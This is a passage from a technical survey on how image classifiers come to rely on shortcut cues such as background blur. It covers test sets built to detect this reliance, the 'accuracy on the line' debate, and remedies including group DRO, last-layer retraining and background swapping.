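Using pairs also makes the test fairly precise. Suppose that among 500 pictures of other subjects, blurring switches the answer to "animal" for 17% and away from "animal" for 2%. The net change is 15 points, with a margin of error of about 3.7 points. If the classifier already labels nearly every animal correctly, blurring can't add many "animal" answers on pictures of animals, so the experimenter should also compare the scores behind the answers.

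The choice of pictures matters more than their number. The other subjects, such as cups, bicycles and garden statues, should be about as large and as central as the animals. A landscape has no obvious foreground, so blurring all of it would only put it out of focus. It would be better to leave a fox-sized patch sharp. *Bokeh Diffusion* can already generate pictures of both animals and other subjects, including a deer, a rabbit, a kayak and a lantern.

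The editing itself could still explain a shift in the classifier's answers. A classifier given an unnatural outline may default to one label, and if that label is "animal", the result will look like a shortcut. Wang and Lu had a related concern and avoided blurring backgrounds because it could produce images unlike any in the training data. This objection is weaker for lens-like blur, which is common in photographs, than for a crude filter. As in the design for planting blur, the sharp pictures should go through the same program with the blur set to zero. Another check is to blur the cup and leave its background sharp. If that also produces more "animal" answers, the classifier is reacting to the editing or the missing detail rather than specifically to a soft background.

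A photographer can vary the background blur without editing by taking each picture twice from a tripod, at f/2.8 and at f/16. At f/16 the blur circles are less than a fifth as wide, but the exposure has to be about 33 times as long for the same brightness. This works for subjects that stay still, such as a bicycle or a mounted specimen, but a live fox will probably move.

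## Testing on newly taken photographs

If replacing a photograph's background changes a classifier's answer, the cause may be the new background or traces of the editing. Newly taken photographs have no such traces, but they differ from the old ones in many ways at once, such as light, camera, place, pose and the photographer's habits. Some researchers have repeated the way an old dataset was collected as closely as they could, while others have told photographers which room to stand in. Accuracy fell in nearly every case, but a fall alone doesn't show that the classifier relied on a shortcut.

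### How to read a drop in accuracy

Suppose a classifier labels 96% of photographs correctly when the background blur agrees with the category (blurred behind animals, sharp otherwise) and 60% when it conflicts. Its total accuracy depends on how common the two kinds of photograph are:

| Blur agrees : blur conflicts | Calculation | Total accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 90:10, as in training | 0.9 × 96 + 0.1 × 60 | 92.4% |
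| 50:50 | 0.5 × 96 + 0.5 × 60 | 78% |
| 10:90 | 0.1 × 96 + 0.9 × 60 | 63.6% |

The classifier is the same in every row. Its accuracy falls by 14.4 percentage points from the 90:10 mix to the 50:50 mix only because more of the photographs conflict with its rule.

Harder photographs can also reduce total accuracy to 78%. This would happen if the mix stayed at 90:10 but the animals were smaller or worse lit, and accuracy fell by 14.4 points in both groups, to 81.6% and 45.6%. Measuring accuracy in each group distinguishes the two explanations, because a change of mix alone leaves the groups at 96% and 60%.

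Measuring group accuracy takes enough photographs in the smaller group. A same-source test of 1,000 photographs contains about 100 conflicting ones, and the 95% margin of error on an accuracy of 60% is then

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4/100) ≈ 0.096

or about ±10 points. That is precise enough to tell 60% from 96%, but not to tell whether a new training method has raised the 60% to 66%. A 50:50 test of the same size has 500 conflicting photographs and a margin of about ±4 points. It is therefore the better instrument for measuring reliance on blur, even if nobody would meet that mix in practice.

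### Repeating the ImageNet procedure

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tried to build a new test set that differed as little as possible from the original. They repeated the original searches on the photo-sharing site Flickr, considering only pictures uploaded at about the same time as the originals. Crowd workers then looked at grids of 48 pictures and selected those that showed the category. The share of workers who select a picture is its selection frequency. The researchers chose ten pictures for each of the 1,000 categories so that the selection frequencies matched those of the original test images.

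On the resulting 10,000 pictures, called ImageNetV2, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. AlexNet dropped from 56.5% to 44.0%, and the best network of the time dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. With so many pictures, the margin of error is at most ±1 point, so chance can't explain the fall.

Overfitting to the test images was an obvious suspect. For almost a decade, researchers had been comparing networks on the same images and keeping the designs that scored well. If that had inflated the scores, the latest designs should have lost the most. Instead, the results lay close to a straight line:

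new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

A network that was one percentage point more accurate on the old images was 1.11 points more accurate on the new ones, so accuracy fell slightly less for the later networks. Recht and colleagues concluded that reuse of the test images was unlikely to have caused the drop, though they could not rule out an effect of reuse that was the same size for every network.

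The choice of pictures from the pool turned out to matter a great deal. They made two more test sets from the same candidates:

| Rule for choosing pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original test images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten most often selected | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

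The researchers had checked the labels in all three sets by hand, so the 14-point range across them came from how readily workers recognised the category.

A year later, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in the matching. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of a picture's selection frequency. The original images had already passed a quality filter and the Flickr candidates had not, so a high-scoring candidate was more likely than an original with the same score to be a mediocre picture that scored well by chance. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching fair coins with rigged coins that always land heads. If someone flips every fair coin ten times and keeps those with ten heads, about one in 1,000 passes. Those coins match the rigged ones on the first ten flips, but would land heads only about half the time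 if flipped again.

They also analysed a simplified version of the selection process, in which a share n/(n + α + β) of the new test set follows the intended distribution and the rest follows that of the unfiltered pool. The number of workers per picture is n, and α and β describe the spread of selection frequencies in the pool. With α = β = 2, ten workers give a share of 71% and 40 workers give 91%. These values are illustrative, but they show why the bias shrinks slowly as more workers judge each picture.

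When 40 new workers judged each picture, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, which had scored slightly higher in the first measurement. Using the new figures without further correction reduced the average drop in accuracy from 11.7 points to 5.7. Modelling the remaining noise reduced it to 3.6 points, with a margin of 1.5, so roughly two thirds of the original drop came from how the pictures were chosen.

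Networks lost more accuracy on the new pictures than people did, even though workers had rejected those pictures more readily. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues trained five people to use the 1,000 categories. On the 590 object categories, people beat the best network of 2020 by 4 points on the original images and by 11 points on ImageNetV2.

For background blur, ImageNetV2 is closer to a same-source test than to a shifted one. Its pictures come from the same site and period as ImageNet's, so the photographers probably had similar habits. If birds have blurred backgrounds equally often in both sets, switching sets neither helps nor hurts a classifier that relies on blur. The pictures could still be useful if someone sorted them by background blur and calculated accuracy for each group. Sorting them at five seconds each would take about 14 hours.

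### Photographs taken to order

People choose which photographs to share on Flickr, and they seldom share pictures of objects in unusual positions or places, such as a chair lying on its side in a bathroom. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) therefore paid crowd workers to photograph household objects at home. For each picture, a program randomly chose one of four kinds of room, one of three viewpoints and one of 50 rotations. An animated box on the worker's phone showed how to hold or place the object. The workers saw no example pictures, because these might have influenced their choice of object.

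Nearly 6,000 workers sent in 95,824 pictures, and the researchers discarded about half. In almost a quarter of the submissions, the worker had photographed a screen instead of a real object. The final test set has 50,000 pictures in 313 categories, 113 of which are also in ImageNet.

On those 113 categories, six leading networks from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet. The later networks did better on both collections, but the gap stayed about the same. In a preliminary test, seven people recognised around 95% of the objects, so most of the pictures were clear enough for a person to identify what they showed.

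Barbu and colleagues attribute much of the drop to the room, the object's rotation and the camera's viewpoint, which they had varied. ResNet-152's accuracy differed by about 15 points between the best and worst rooms, 20 between rotations and 15 between viewpoints. But they ranked the settings within each object category before averaging, which produces a gap even if the setting has no effect. A category has about 160 pictures, or 40 per room. At ResNet-152's overall accuracy of 29%, chance alone would put the best of four rooms about 15 points above the worst, or somewhat less because accuracy varies between categories. The published gap for rooms is therefore weak evidence that the background mattered. It would have been safer to decide beforehand which rooms are typical for each object, such as kitchens for teapots, and compare those with the rest.

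Researchers also dispute what the test measures. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), a reanalysis, objects that the networks had to label whole cluttered scenes, although they were built to recognise single objects. If a teapot stands on a sofa, for example, the test counts "sofa" as a wrong answer even though the picture shows a sofa. Barbu and colleagues describe the objects as mostly central and rarely hidden, and many of the backgrounds as not particularly cluttered, so the objection probably applies to some pictures much more than to others.

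The pictures probably contain little background blur, because the workers took them with phones. If the phone lens from the first section is focused on an object 30 cm away, a wall at 3 m has a blur circle about 2 pixels wide in a 256-pixel image. A network that relied on seeing a sharp subject against a blurred background could not use that cue here. This might explain part of the 40-to-45-point drop, but Barbu and colleagues recorded the room, rotation and viewpoint of each picture, not its blur.

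### Changing only the camera settings

In ImageNet-ES, the scene stays the same and the camera changes. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a large screen in a dark room and photographed them 202,000 times. They switched two ceiling lamps on and off and varied the sensor's light sensitivity (ISO), the exposure time and the aperture. The test half of the collection has 27 combinations of settings, plus pictures for which the camera chose the exposure itself:

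| Network | Original pictures | Automatic exposure | All 27 settings | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3% | 32.2% | 50.2% | 80.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1% | 51.4% | 58.1% | 83.8% |
| OpenCLIP, largest version | 94.7% | 79.1% | 77.6% | 94.7% |
| DINOv2, largest version | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.6% | 94.2% |

At the best camera setting the networks lost little or no accuracy, so photographing a screen does not by itself do much harm. Automatic exposure, which manufacturers design to please people, lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 54 points. Some of the pictures that networks classified best were so bright that people struggled to see what they showed. The two large networks at the bottom of the table were trained on much bigger collections and were far less sensitive to the settings.

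Most of this concerns brightness and noise. Across the test's range of settings, ISO changes the brightness 64-fold, exposure time 250-fold and aperture only about 10-fold. A successor, ImageNet-ES Diverse, has 192,000 photographs of things that don't emit light, according to *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025). *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) explains that these things are printed pictures under six kinds of lighting. Paper is as flat as a screen, so the aperture still can't blur the background separately from the object. A version that tested background blur would need solid objects placed some distance in front of their backgrounds.

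Imitating camera settings with software would be easier, but the results may not carry over to real photographs. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compared 204 ImageNet networks under 213 test conditions. Networks that coped well with artificial changes, such as added noise, often did little or no better than others on naturally different photographs. Similarly, when Baek and colleagues added two strong kinds of digital alteration to ResNet-50's training, its accuracy rose from 51.7% to 57.4% on digitally damaged pictures but fell from 50.4% to 49.1% on ImageNet-ES.

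### Wildlife pictures without a photographer

A camera trap is an automatic camera that takes a picture when something moves in front of it. No photographer chooses a long lens for a shy animal, centers it or waits until it is in focus, so the habits that link blur to animals in AnimalDB and the Corel library don't affect these pictures. A trap also photographs the same clearing with and without an animal, whereas in the professional collections the pictures without animals show quite different scenery from the animal portraits.

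Every picture from one camera trap has the same background. If most of the bobcats in the training set walked past one particular camera, a network can learn to identify bobcats by the fallen log in its view. It will then do well on held-out pictures from that camera and badly at a new site. For this reason, Sara Beery and co-authors divided the pictures by location in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), and the later benchmark collection WILDS does the same with the larger iWildCam set. Miller, Taori and colleagues point out in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) that the cameras in iWildCam differ markedly in angle, lighting and background.

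In the version of Terra Incognita now commonly used, networks are trained on ten categories of pictures from three locations and tested on 6,122 pictures from a fourth. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows two kinds of bobcat picture from the fourth location. Some resemble the training pictures, with the animal centred and in daylight. In others, the bobcat is partly hidden by vegetation or photographed in infrared.

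A classifier trained on professional portraits would face all of these difficulties at once on camera-trap pictures from a forest. A conservation group could use its score to decide whether to use the classifier, but could not conclude from a low score that the missing blur was the cause. The pictures would be more informative if they were used to build the four-way test of background blur in the previous section. The empty frames show a real background without an animal, usually sharp throughout, and the same camera has photographed animals in front of the same trees.

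### Chest X-rays from other hospitals

With medical images, as with photographs, a classifier can rely on how the image was taken instead of what it shows. In 2018 John Zech and co-authors trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays and tested them on X-rays from other hospitals. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on these than on new X-rays from the hospitals that supplied the training images. The networks could also identify with high accuracy which hospital an X-ray came from. One possible clue was the small metal token that staff place beside the patient to mark left and right.

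Recognising the hospital helps a network detect pneumonia if the disease is more common at one hospital than another. Suppose a training set has 1,000 X-rays from each of two hospitals, with 330 cases of pneumonia at hospital A and 10 at hospital B. Then 97% of the pneumonia cases come from A, but only 40% of the other X-rays do. A network that has learned only to recognise A's tokens can separate sick from healthy patients fairly well on these X-rays, but not at a third hospital with different tokens.

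Alex DeGrave and co-authors found a more extreme version in 2021, in networks built to detect COVID-19 in X-rays. Many developers had taken the X-rays of infected patients from one source and those of other patients from another, so the networks could use any difference between the sources as a cue. They looked accurate on held-out images but failed on images from new hospitals.

### When same-source and shifted accuracy rise together

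Miller and colleagues tested more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on a same-source test against its accuracy on a shifted one. They used the probit scale, on which 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. On this scale, the models often lay close to a straight line, a pattern the researchers called "accuracy on the line". If shortcuts were common, one might instead expect some networks to gain accuracy on same-source tests and lose it on shifted ones. The line accounted for 99.6% of the variation between models for ImageNet and ImageNetV2, and 98.4% for satellite pictures from later years. For new camera traps, it accounted for 88% among networks already trained on ImageNet but only 54% among networks trained from scratch.

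Training longer, using more pictures or changing the design moved a model along the line but rarely off it. One exception was spotting tumours in microscope images of tissue, where models with 95% accuracy on images from the original hospitals scored anywhere between 50% (no better than guessing) and 95% on images from a new one.

A line can arise without any shortcut. Recht and colleagues had proposed a simple account in which each model has a skill s, and the difficulty of the pictures follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The model's accuracy is then

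Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1))

where Φ converts the probit scale back to a percentage. Take σ = 1 and raise the mean difficulty from 0 to 0.7. A model with s = 2 falls from 92% to 82%, and one with s = 1 falls from 76% to 58%. Both do worse, the better model stays ahead, and on the probit scale all such models lie on one straight line. Recht and colleagues offered this only as an illustration, but it shows that a large drop and an orderly line can both come from harder pictures.

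In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that most leading benchmarks do not test for shortcuts. Many other researchers took the linear pattern as a sign that shortcuts seldom do harm in practice. Salaudeen and colleagues derived the conditions under which a shifted test reveals reliance on spurious cues, and showed that the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most leading benchmarks still show the line. They recommend looking for events that break a correlation naturally, such as a pandemic. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* illustrates the problem with a network that learns that animals on green grass are cows, because the camels in its training pictures stand on sand. New pictures of cows in other meadows would not expose this shortcut, because the network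 would still label them correctly.

In the blur example, the share of conflicting photographs has to rise from 10% to more than one in six before a classifier that ignores blur overtakes one that relies on it. The classifier that relies on blur gets 96% right when the photographs don't conflict and 60% when they do, while the other gets 90% right in both groups. On the original mix, the classifier that relies on blur leads by 92.4% to 90%. It still leads by 90.6% to 90% if the conflicting share rises to 15%, but at 50:50 it trails by 78% to 90%. It would therefore still score higher on a benchmark with the 15% share, which would contribute to the impression that accuracy rises together on both tests.

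Even a 50:50 test can produce an upward line if all the models use the shortcut. A stronger classifier with group accuracies of 98% and 70% would score 95.2% on the original mix and 84% at 50:50, compared with 92.4% and 78% for the first classifier. Both would still rely on blur. The line shows how the models compare with each other, but it doesn't measure how well any of them would do without the shortcut.

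Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues then went back to existing benchmarks to look for what the averages hide. For each one they trained between 710 and 4,200 models. A search program looked for a subset of the shifted test on which the models that did better on the same-source test did worse. The table gives the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation (−0.3 or lower):

| Shifted test | All images | Largest such subset |
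|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
| Tissue images from another hospital (hospital 5) | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
| Objects in another photo collection | 2,656 | 800 (30%) |
| Animals at another camera trap | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
| Sketches instead of photographs and paintings | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

The correlation was 0.86 on all the chest X-rays but −0.60 on the subset of 55,000. At the new camera trap, it was 0.89 on the full test set and −0.77 on a subset of up to 1,000 pictures, which included the half-hidden and infrared bobcats.

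A search for a negative correlation will usually find one somewhere, so Salaudeen and colleagues checked each subset on models they had not used in the search. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the images that most models got wrong showed only a weak one. The negative correlation therefore does not simply reflect difficult images. This is good evidence that the averages combine images on which progress raises accuracy with images on which it lowers accuracy.

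It is less clear whether shortcuts are the reason. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to turn the correlation negative. The bobcat pictures suggest that the better models relied on daylight, but infrared pictures also lack colour and have unusual contrast. To settle the question, someone would have to compare pictures of the same animals at the same site that differ only in the light.

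### Models trained on pictures and text

CLIP and similar models learn from captioned web pictures, which are far more varied than the images in ImageNet. In 2024, Wang and co-authors built the CounterAnimal dataset to test whether such models still depend on backgrounds. According to *SwordBench* (2026), it contains photographs of 45 kinds of animal from iNaturalist, an app for recording wildlife. One part shows each animal in its usual surroundings, and the other shows it in unusual ones, such as a polar bear on grass. Unlike the birds in Waterbirds, these animals were photographed in the surroundings shown.

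All the CLIP models tested did more than 5 points worse on the unusual backgrounds. But *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports that for some models the gap hardly changed when the animal was separated out with a mask to reduce the influence of the background. It stayed at around 10 points for one model and 6 for another, so at least for these the background can't be the only cause. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes the errors mainly to viewpoint, the size of the animal in the picture and confusion between similar species. This is plausible, because a photograph of a polar bear on grass can differ from one of a polar bear on ice in more than the background. ImageNet-9 avoided this problem by moving the same cut-out object between backgrounds, but this left visible edges. *Concept Regions Matter* also introduces COVAR, a set of generated pictures that varies these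 properties systematically for each kind of object, and uses it to test 18 versions of CLIP.

*From What to How* (2025) compared CLIP with conventional classifiers on pictures with misleading cues, including 50 cues that Neuhaus and colleagues had found in ImageNet. CLIP handled these better, and its larger versions did best. It had much more trouble with ambiguous names, such as "crane" for the bird and the machine, and with pictures that contained written words. Training on captions seems to have weakened some shortcuts but added others that depend on language.

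Large vision-language models answer questions about pictures in words. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests them by starting from mistakes rather than from a suspected cue. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 11,225 of 55,911 multiple-choice questions wrongly. It then flagged 1,717 of those errors that a spurious cue might explain, and people accepted 194 of them. In one kind of case, an umbrella leads the model to answer that it is raining even though the sun is visible.

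For each of the 194 questions, an image generator made ten pictures with the cue and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. The researchers kept a question if at least one of three models scored at least 30 points lower with the cue than without it. The remaining 124 questions and their generated pictures make up SpuriVerse.

| Model | 124 original questions | Generated pictures with the cue | Ordinary questions |
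|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |

All 15 models in the study did worse than guessing on the original questions. For GPT-4o this was inevitable, because the researchers had selected questions that it got wrong, and other models with similar training probably make many of the same mistakes. The generated pictures are a fairer test. The better models scored around 50% on them, more than 30 points below their scores on ordinary questions. But the ordinary questions may be easier in other ways, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the cues.

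The 30-point threshold is also lenient with only ten pictures per group. A model that gets 70% right with or without the cue would pass it by chance about 11% of the time, and each question has three models that could do so. Since 64% of the questions passed, chance can't account for most of them, but some of the 124 that passed may not involve a real shortcut.

When Yang and colleagues told the models to watch out for misleading features, GPT-4o's score on the original questions rose from 16% to 42%. With that prompt, it could evidently detect the right evidence in many of the pictures. All of these models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so the percentages apply to that generation. The misleading cues come mainly from the content of a picture, such as an object that often appears alongside another or a figure that dominates the scene.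 None of the researchers' six types of cue concerns photographic technique, which would include background blur.

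## Trials of remedies

A developer who suspects that a classifier relies on background blur can change the training photographs, the training procedure or part of the finished network. Researchers have tried all three on classifiers that relied on other cues, such as landscapes, watermarks and compression settings, but apparently not on classifiers that relied on background blur. The remedies differ in how much the developer has to know about the cue beforehand, and in some trials the researchers used information that a developer would not normally have.

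### Changing the mix of photographs

In the dataset of 1,000 photographs, 450 of the animals have blurred backgrounds and 50 have sharp ones, while 50 of the scenes without animals are blurred and 450 are sharp. The most direct remedy is to collect 400 more animals with sharp backgrounds and 400 more blurred scenes without animals. Each of the four groups then has 450 photographs, and blur no longer helps to predict the label. In the two-cue model, the weight on blur stays at 0 throughout training, because the photographs whose blur agrees with the label cancel out those whose blur conflicts with it. In the case of the half-hidden foxes, balance also reduces the chance that all ten ambiguous photographs follow the blur rule from 35% to about 0.1%.

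Portraits and close-ups of flowers can supply the blurred scenes, and camera traps can supply animals in front of sharp backgrounds. The new collection should also include empty frames from the same traps, so that the classifier doesn't learn to associate the look of camera-trap pictures with animals.

A developer who can't collect more photographs can rebalance the existing ones. They can discard photographs until each group has 50, which leaves only 200, or keep all 1,000 and count each of the 100 exceptions nine times, which is called reweighting. Portrait experiments by Sagawa and colleagues showed that discarding works better for large networks. Once a network has memorised the exceptions, its error on them is near zero, so multiplying that error by nine changes almost nothing.

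Discarding most of the portraits did not raise the average error. A large network trained on groups of equal size got 11.1% of all new images wrong, compared with 11.3% for a small network trained with reweighting. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) reports that simple balancing matches more specialised methods and trains faster. Balancing still requires someone to record the cue for every training photograph.

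### Minimising the loss of the worst group

Standard training minimises the average loss, the error measure that each training step tries to reduce. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds, instead minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

minimise over θ: max over g of L_g(θ)

where θ stands for the network's parameters and L_g is the average loss on group g. The algorithm keeps a weight q_g for each group, with all the weights adding up to 1, and repeats four steps:

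1. Pick a group at random and draw a training photograph from it.
2. Multiply that group's weight by e^(η_q × ℓ), where ℓ is the loss on the photograph and η_q is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum.
4. Change the parameters in the direction that reduces ℓ, by an amount proportional to q_g.

Suppose the four groups start with weights of 0.25, η_q is 0.1, and a fox against a sharp background has a loss of 2. The weight of the fox's group rises to 0.25 × e^0.2 ≈ 0.305. Dividing all four weights by their sum then brings it to 0.289 and the other three to 0.237 each. If the network keeps misclassifying such foxes, their group gains more and more influence on training.

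The method works poorly if the network can fit every training photograph. All the group losses then approach zero, including the highest, and the algorithm has almost nothing left to correct. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined it with strong weight decay or stopped training early:

| Worst-group accuracy on new images | Waterbirds, standard | Waterbirds, group DRO | Portraits, standard | Portraits, group DRO |
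|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings, long training | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong weight decay | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Weight decay and early stopping made standard training worse, because a network that can't fit all the training data loses accuracy on the rare groups first. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) prevents this.

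Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and test. With strong weight decay, the gap was 15.4 percentage points for the smallest Waterbirds group and 1.0 for the largest. The researchers compensated by adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of photographs in the group and C is a tuned constant. The added term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land. This adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

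### Refitting the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, retrained only a network's last layer, which turns the features into a label. They first trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds in the ordinary way, with the correlation intact. They then replaced its last layer with a new linear classifier, fitted to the features of a small, separate set of photographs in which all the groups were the same size. They did this ten times with different balanced subsets and averaged the weights. A penalty on large weights let the classifier drop unneeded features.

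With a new last layer, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on the portraits. Average accuracy fell by about 4 points on both. Since the new layer can only recombine existing features, the network must already have learned to recognise the birds, even though its original last layer gave too much weight to the landscape.

A second experiment supports this. The researchers trained networks with different correlations and tested them on the usual pictures and on birds against plain grey:

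| Training images whose background matches the bird | Worst group, usual backgrounds | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

Even the network whose Waterbirds training images included no waterbirds on land recognised the birds about as well as the other two once the landscape was removed. But all three networks had already learned to classify ImageNet images, so they did not have to learn about birds from Waterbirds alone.

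A network trained on images with spurious cues does not always learn features of the object that refitting its last layer could recover. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, trained a ResNet-18 from scratch to tell cats from dogs in small pictures with four planted cues: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each cue indicated the correct animal 95% of the time. Refitting the last layer on edited pictures gave a worst-group accuracy of only 19.0%, compared with 71.3% for retraining the whole network. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested last-layer retraining on medical images and found that it can improve worst-group accuracy but leaves the classifier susceptible to spurious correlations.

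Refitting only the last layer has limits, even when the network was trained on all of ImageNet. Geirhos and co-authors built test pictures in which an object's shape indicates one category and its surface texture another. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 21.4% of them by shape. After Kirichenko and colleagues refitted its last layer on pictures with altered textures, the share rose to 34.0%. A network trained entirely on such pictures reached 81.4%.

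For blur, refitting the last layer is also a diagnostic test that takes little compute. If a linear classifier fitted to balanced photographs can recognise foxes in front of sharp backgrounds, the features are adequate and the fault is in the last layer. If not, the developer has to retrain more of the network.

### Swapping backgrounds

All of these remedies need images that break the correlation, such as animals in front of sharp backgrounds. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) describes a way to create such images.

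First, a person divides a few hundred photographs into a coarse grid and marks the squares that contain the object. For Waterbirds, 287 photographs were enough. A small network learns from these to find the object in all the other training photographs. A second network fills the hole the object leaves in its background. During training, a program takes a random object, resizes, shifts and rotates it, and pastes it onto a random background. The program chooses the background by picking a category at random and then one of that category's backgrounds, so nobody has to label them.

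When the Waterbirds training set included some birds on mismatched backgrounds, background swapping achieved a worst-group accuracy more than 2 points above the 90.7% that last-layer retraining reached in the same trial. Its advantage was much larger when Roder and Schweighofer removed all the mismatched images. Background swapping then scored 92.2%, compared with 33.4% for standard training, 27.6% for group DRO and 15.1% for last-layer retraining. The best alternative scored 79.1% but needed an exact outline of every bird.

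Filling with the photograph's average colour instead of using a neural network lowered accuracy by only about 2 points. Accuracy fell sharply when the researchers marked only squares that lay entirely inside the bird, probably because parts of the bird stayed in the background. Marking too many squares did little harm.

Swapping backgrounds could work against blur because a background keeps its blur when it moves. A fox pasted onto a sharp landscape, or the blurred grass left after a program removes a fox, would supply the missing exceptions to the pattern that animals appear against blurred backgrounds. The developer would also have to paste bicycles and cups into the other pictures, so that the classifier doesn't learn pasted edges as a new cue.

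Blurring alone can also remove the correlation. If a program blurs the backgrounds of 400 of the 450 sharp photographs without an animal, 90% of the photographs in both categories have blurred backgrounds. This requires no new photographs of animals, but the training set still has only 50 animals in front of sharp backgrounds, and editing traces require the same precautions as in the design for planting blur.

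### Remedies that need no knowledge of the cue

General-purpose alterations of training pictures are more convenient, but they can reduce worst-group accuracy. Roder and Schweighofer combined colour changes with mixup, which blends two pictures and their labels, and CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one picture into another and divides the label by area. On Waterbirds without exceptions, worst-group accuracy fell from 33.4% to 15.9%. A likely reason is that CutMix divides the label regardless of what the rectangle shows, so a rectangle of empty water counts towards "waterbird" as much as one of the same size containing a duck.

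In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026) inserted a fixed block from a language model between the image network and its final classifier, hoping it would favour meaningful features. Accuracy for waterbirds on land rose from 12.5% to 20.2%, but the network still misclassified about four in five of these images.

Alavi's method, PEEL, starts from a list of possible edits, such as replacing the background or removing a watermark. A program applies each edit and measures how much the network's score changes. Someone checks that a sample of the influential edits don't change the object, and the network is then retrained on edited pictures. In another version, language and image models propose the edits by comparing the network's mistakes with its most confident correct answers.

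| Remedy | What the developer must supply | Waterbirds, worst group | Standard training, same trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw equally from all groups (Sagawa and colleagues) | Group of every training photo | 88.0% | 63.7% |
| Group DRO (Sagawa and colleagues) | Group of every training photo | 91.4% | 63.7% |
| Last-layer retraining (Kirichenko and colleagues) | Group of every photo in a smaller set | 92.9% | 74.9% |
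| Background swapping (Roder and Schweighofer) | Position of the object in 287 photos | Over 92.7% | 74.9% |
| PEEL, exact edits (Alavi) | List of edits and the means to make them perfectly | 94.0% | 74.1% |
| PEEL, generated edits (Alavi) | No list of cues | 80.0% | 74.1% |

The 94.0% is the highest of these results, but the top few are too close to rank. They also roughly match the 91.9% that Kirichenko and colleagues got by training without the correlation. Most of the remaining errors may have little to do with the landscape, since networks misclassified about 6% of the worst group even against a plain grey background.

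The last two rows show how much the result depends on perfect edits. Alavi could exchange the landscapes in Waterbirds exactly, but objects and backgrounds are harder to separate in ordinary photographs. Only 14–43% of the accepted generated edits changed the type of background, depending on the dataset and run. Edits that damage the object do more harm. In a version of Waterbirds with an added watermark, Alavi trained a network to ignore the background and then let in 5% of edits that replaced the bird but kept its old label. Worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%.

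### Making networks less sensitive to camera traces

Stojnić and colleagues tried two remedies on the natural correlations in ImageNet, without adding stronger ones. They first changed the random alterations made to the training pictures. Their ResNet-50 already trained with RandAugment, a standard mixture of alterations, and removing any of these generally made the model more sensitive to how a picture was processed or taken. Adding random Gaussian blur noticeably reduced its sensitivity to compression and resizing but had little effect on its sensitivity to camera cues. Combining colour jitter, blur and conversion to greyscale greatly reduced both kinds of sensitivity. DINOv2, one of the least sensitive encoders, was trained with the same three alterations.

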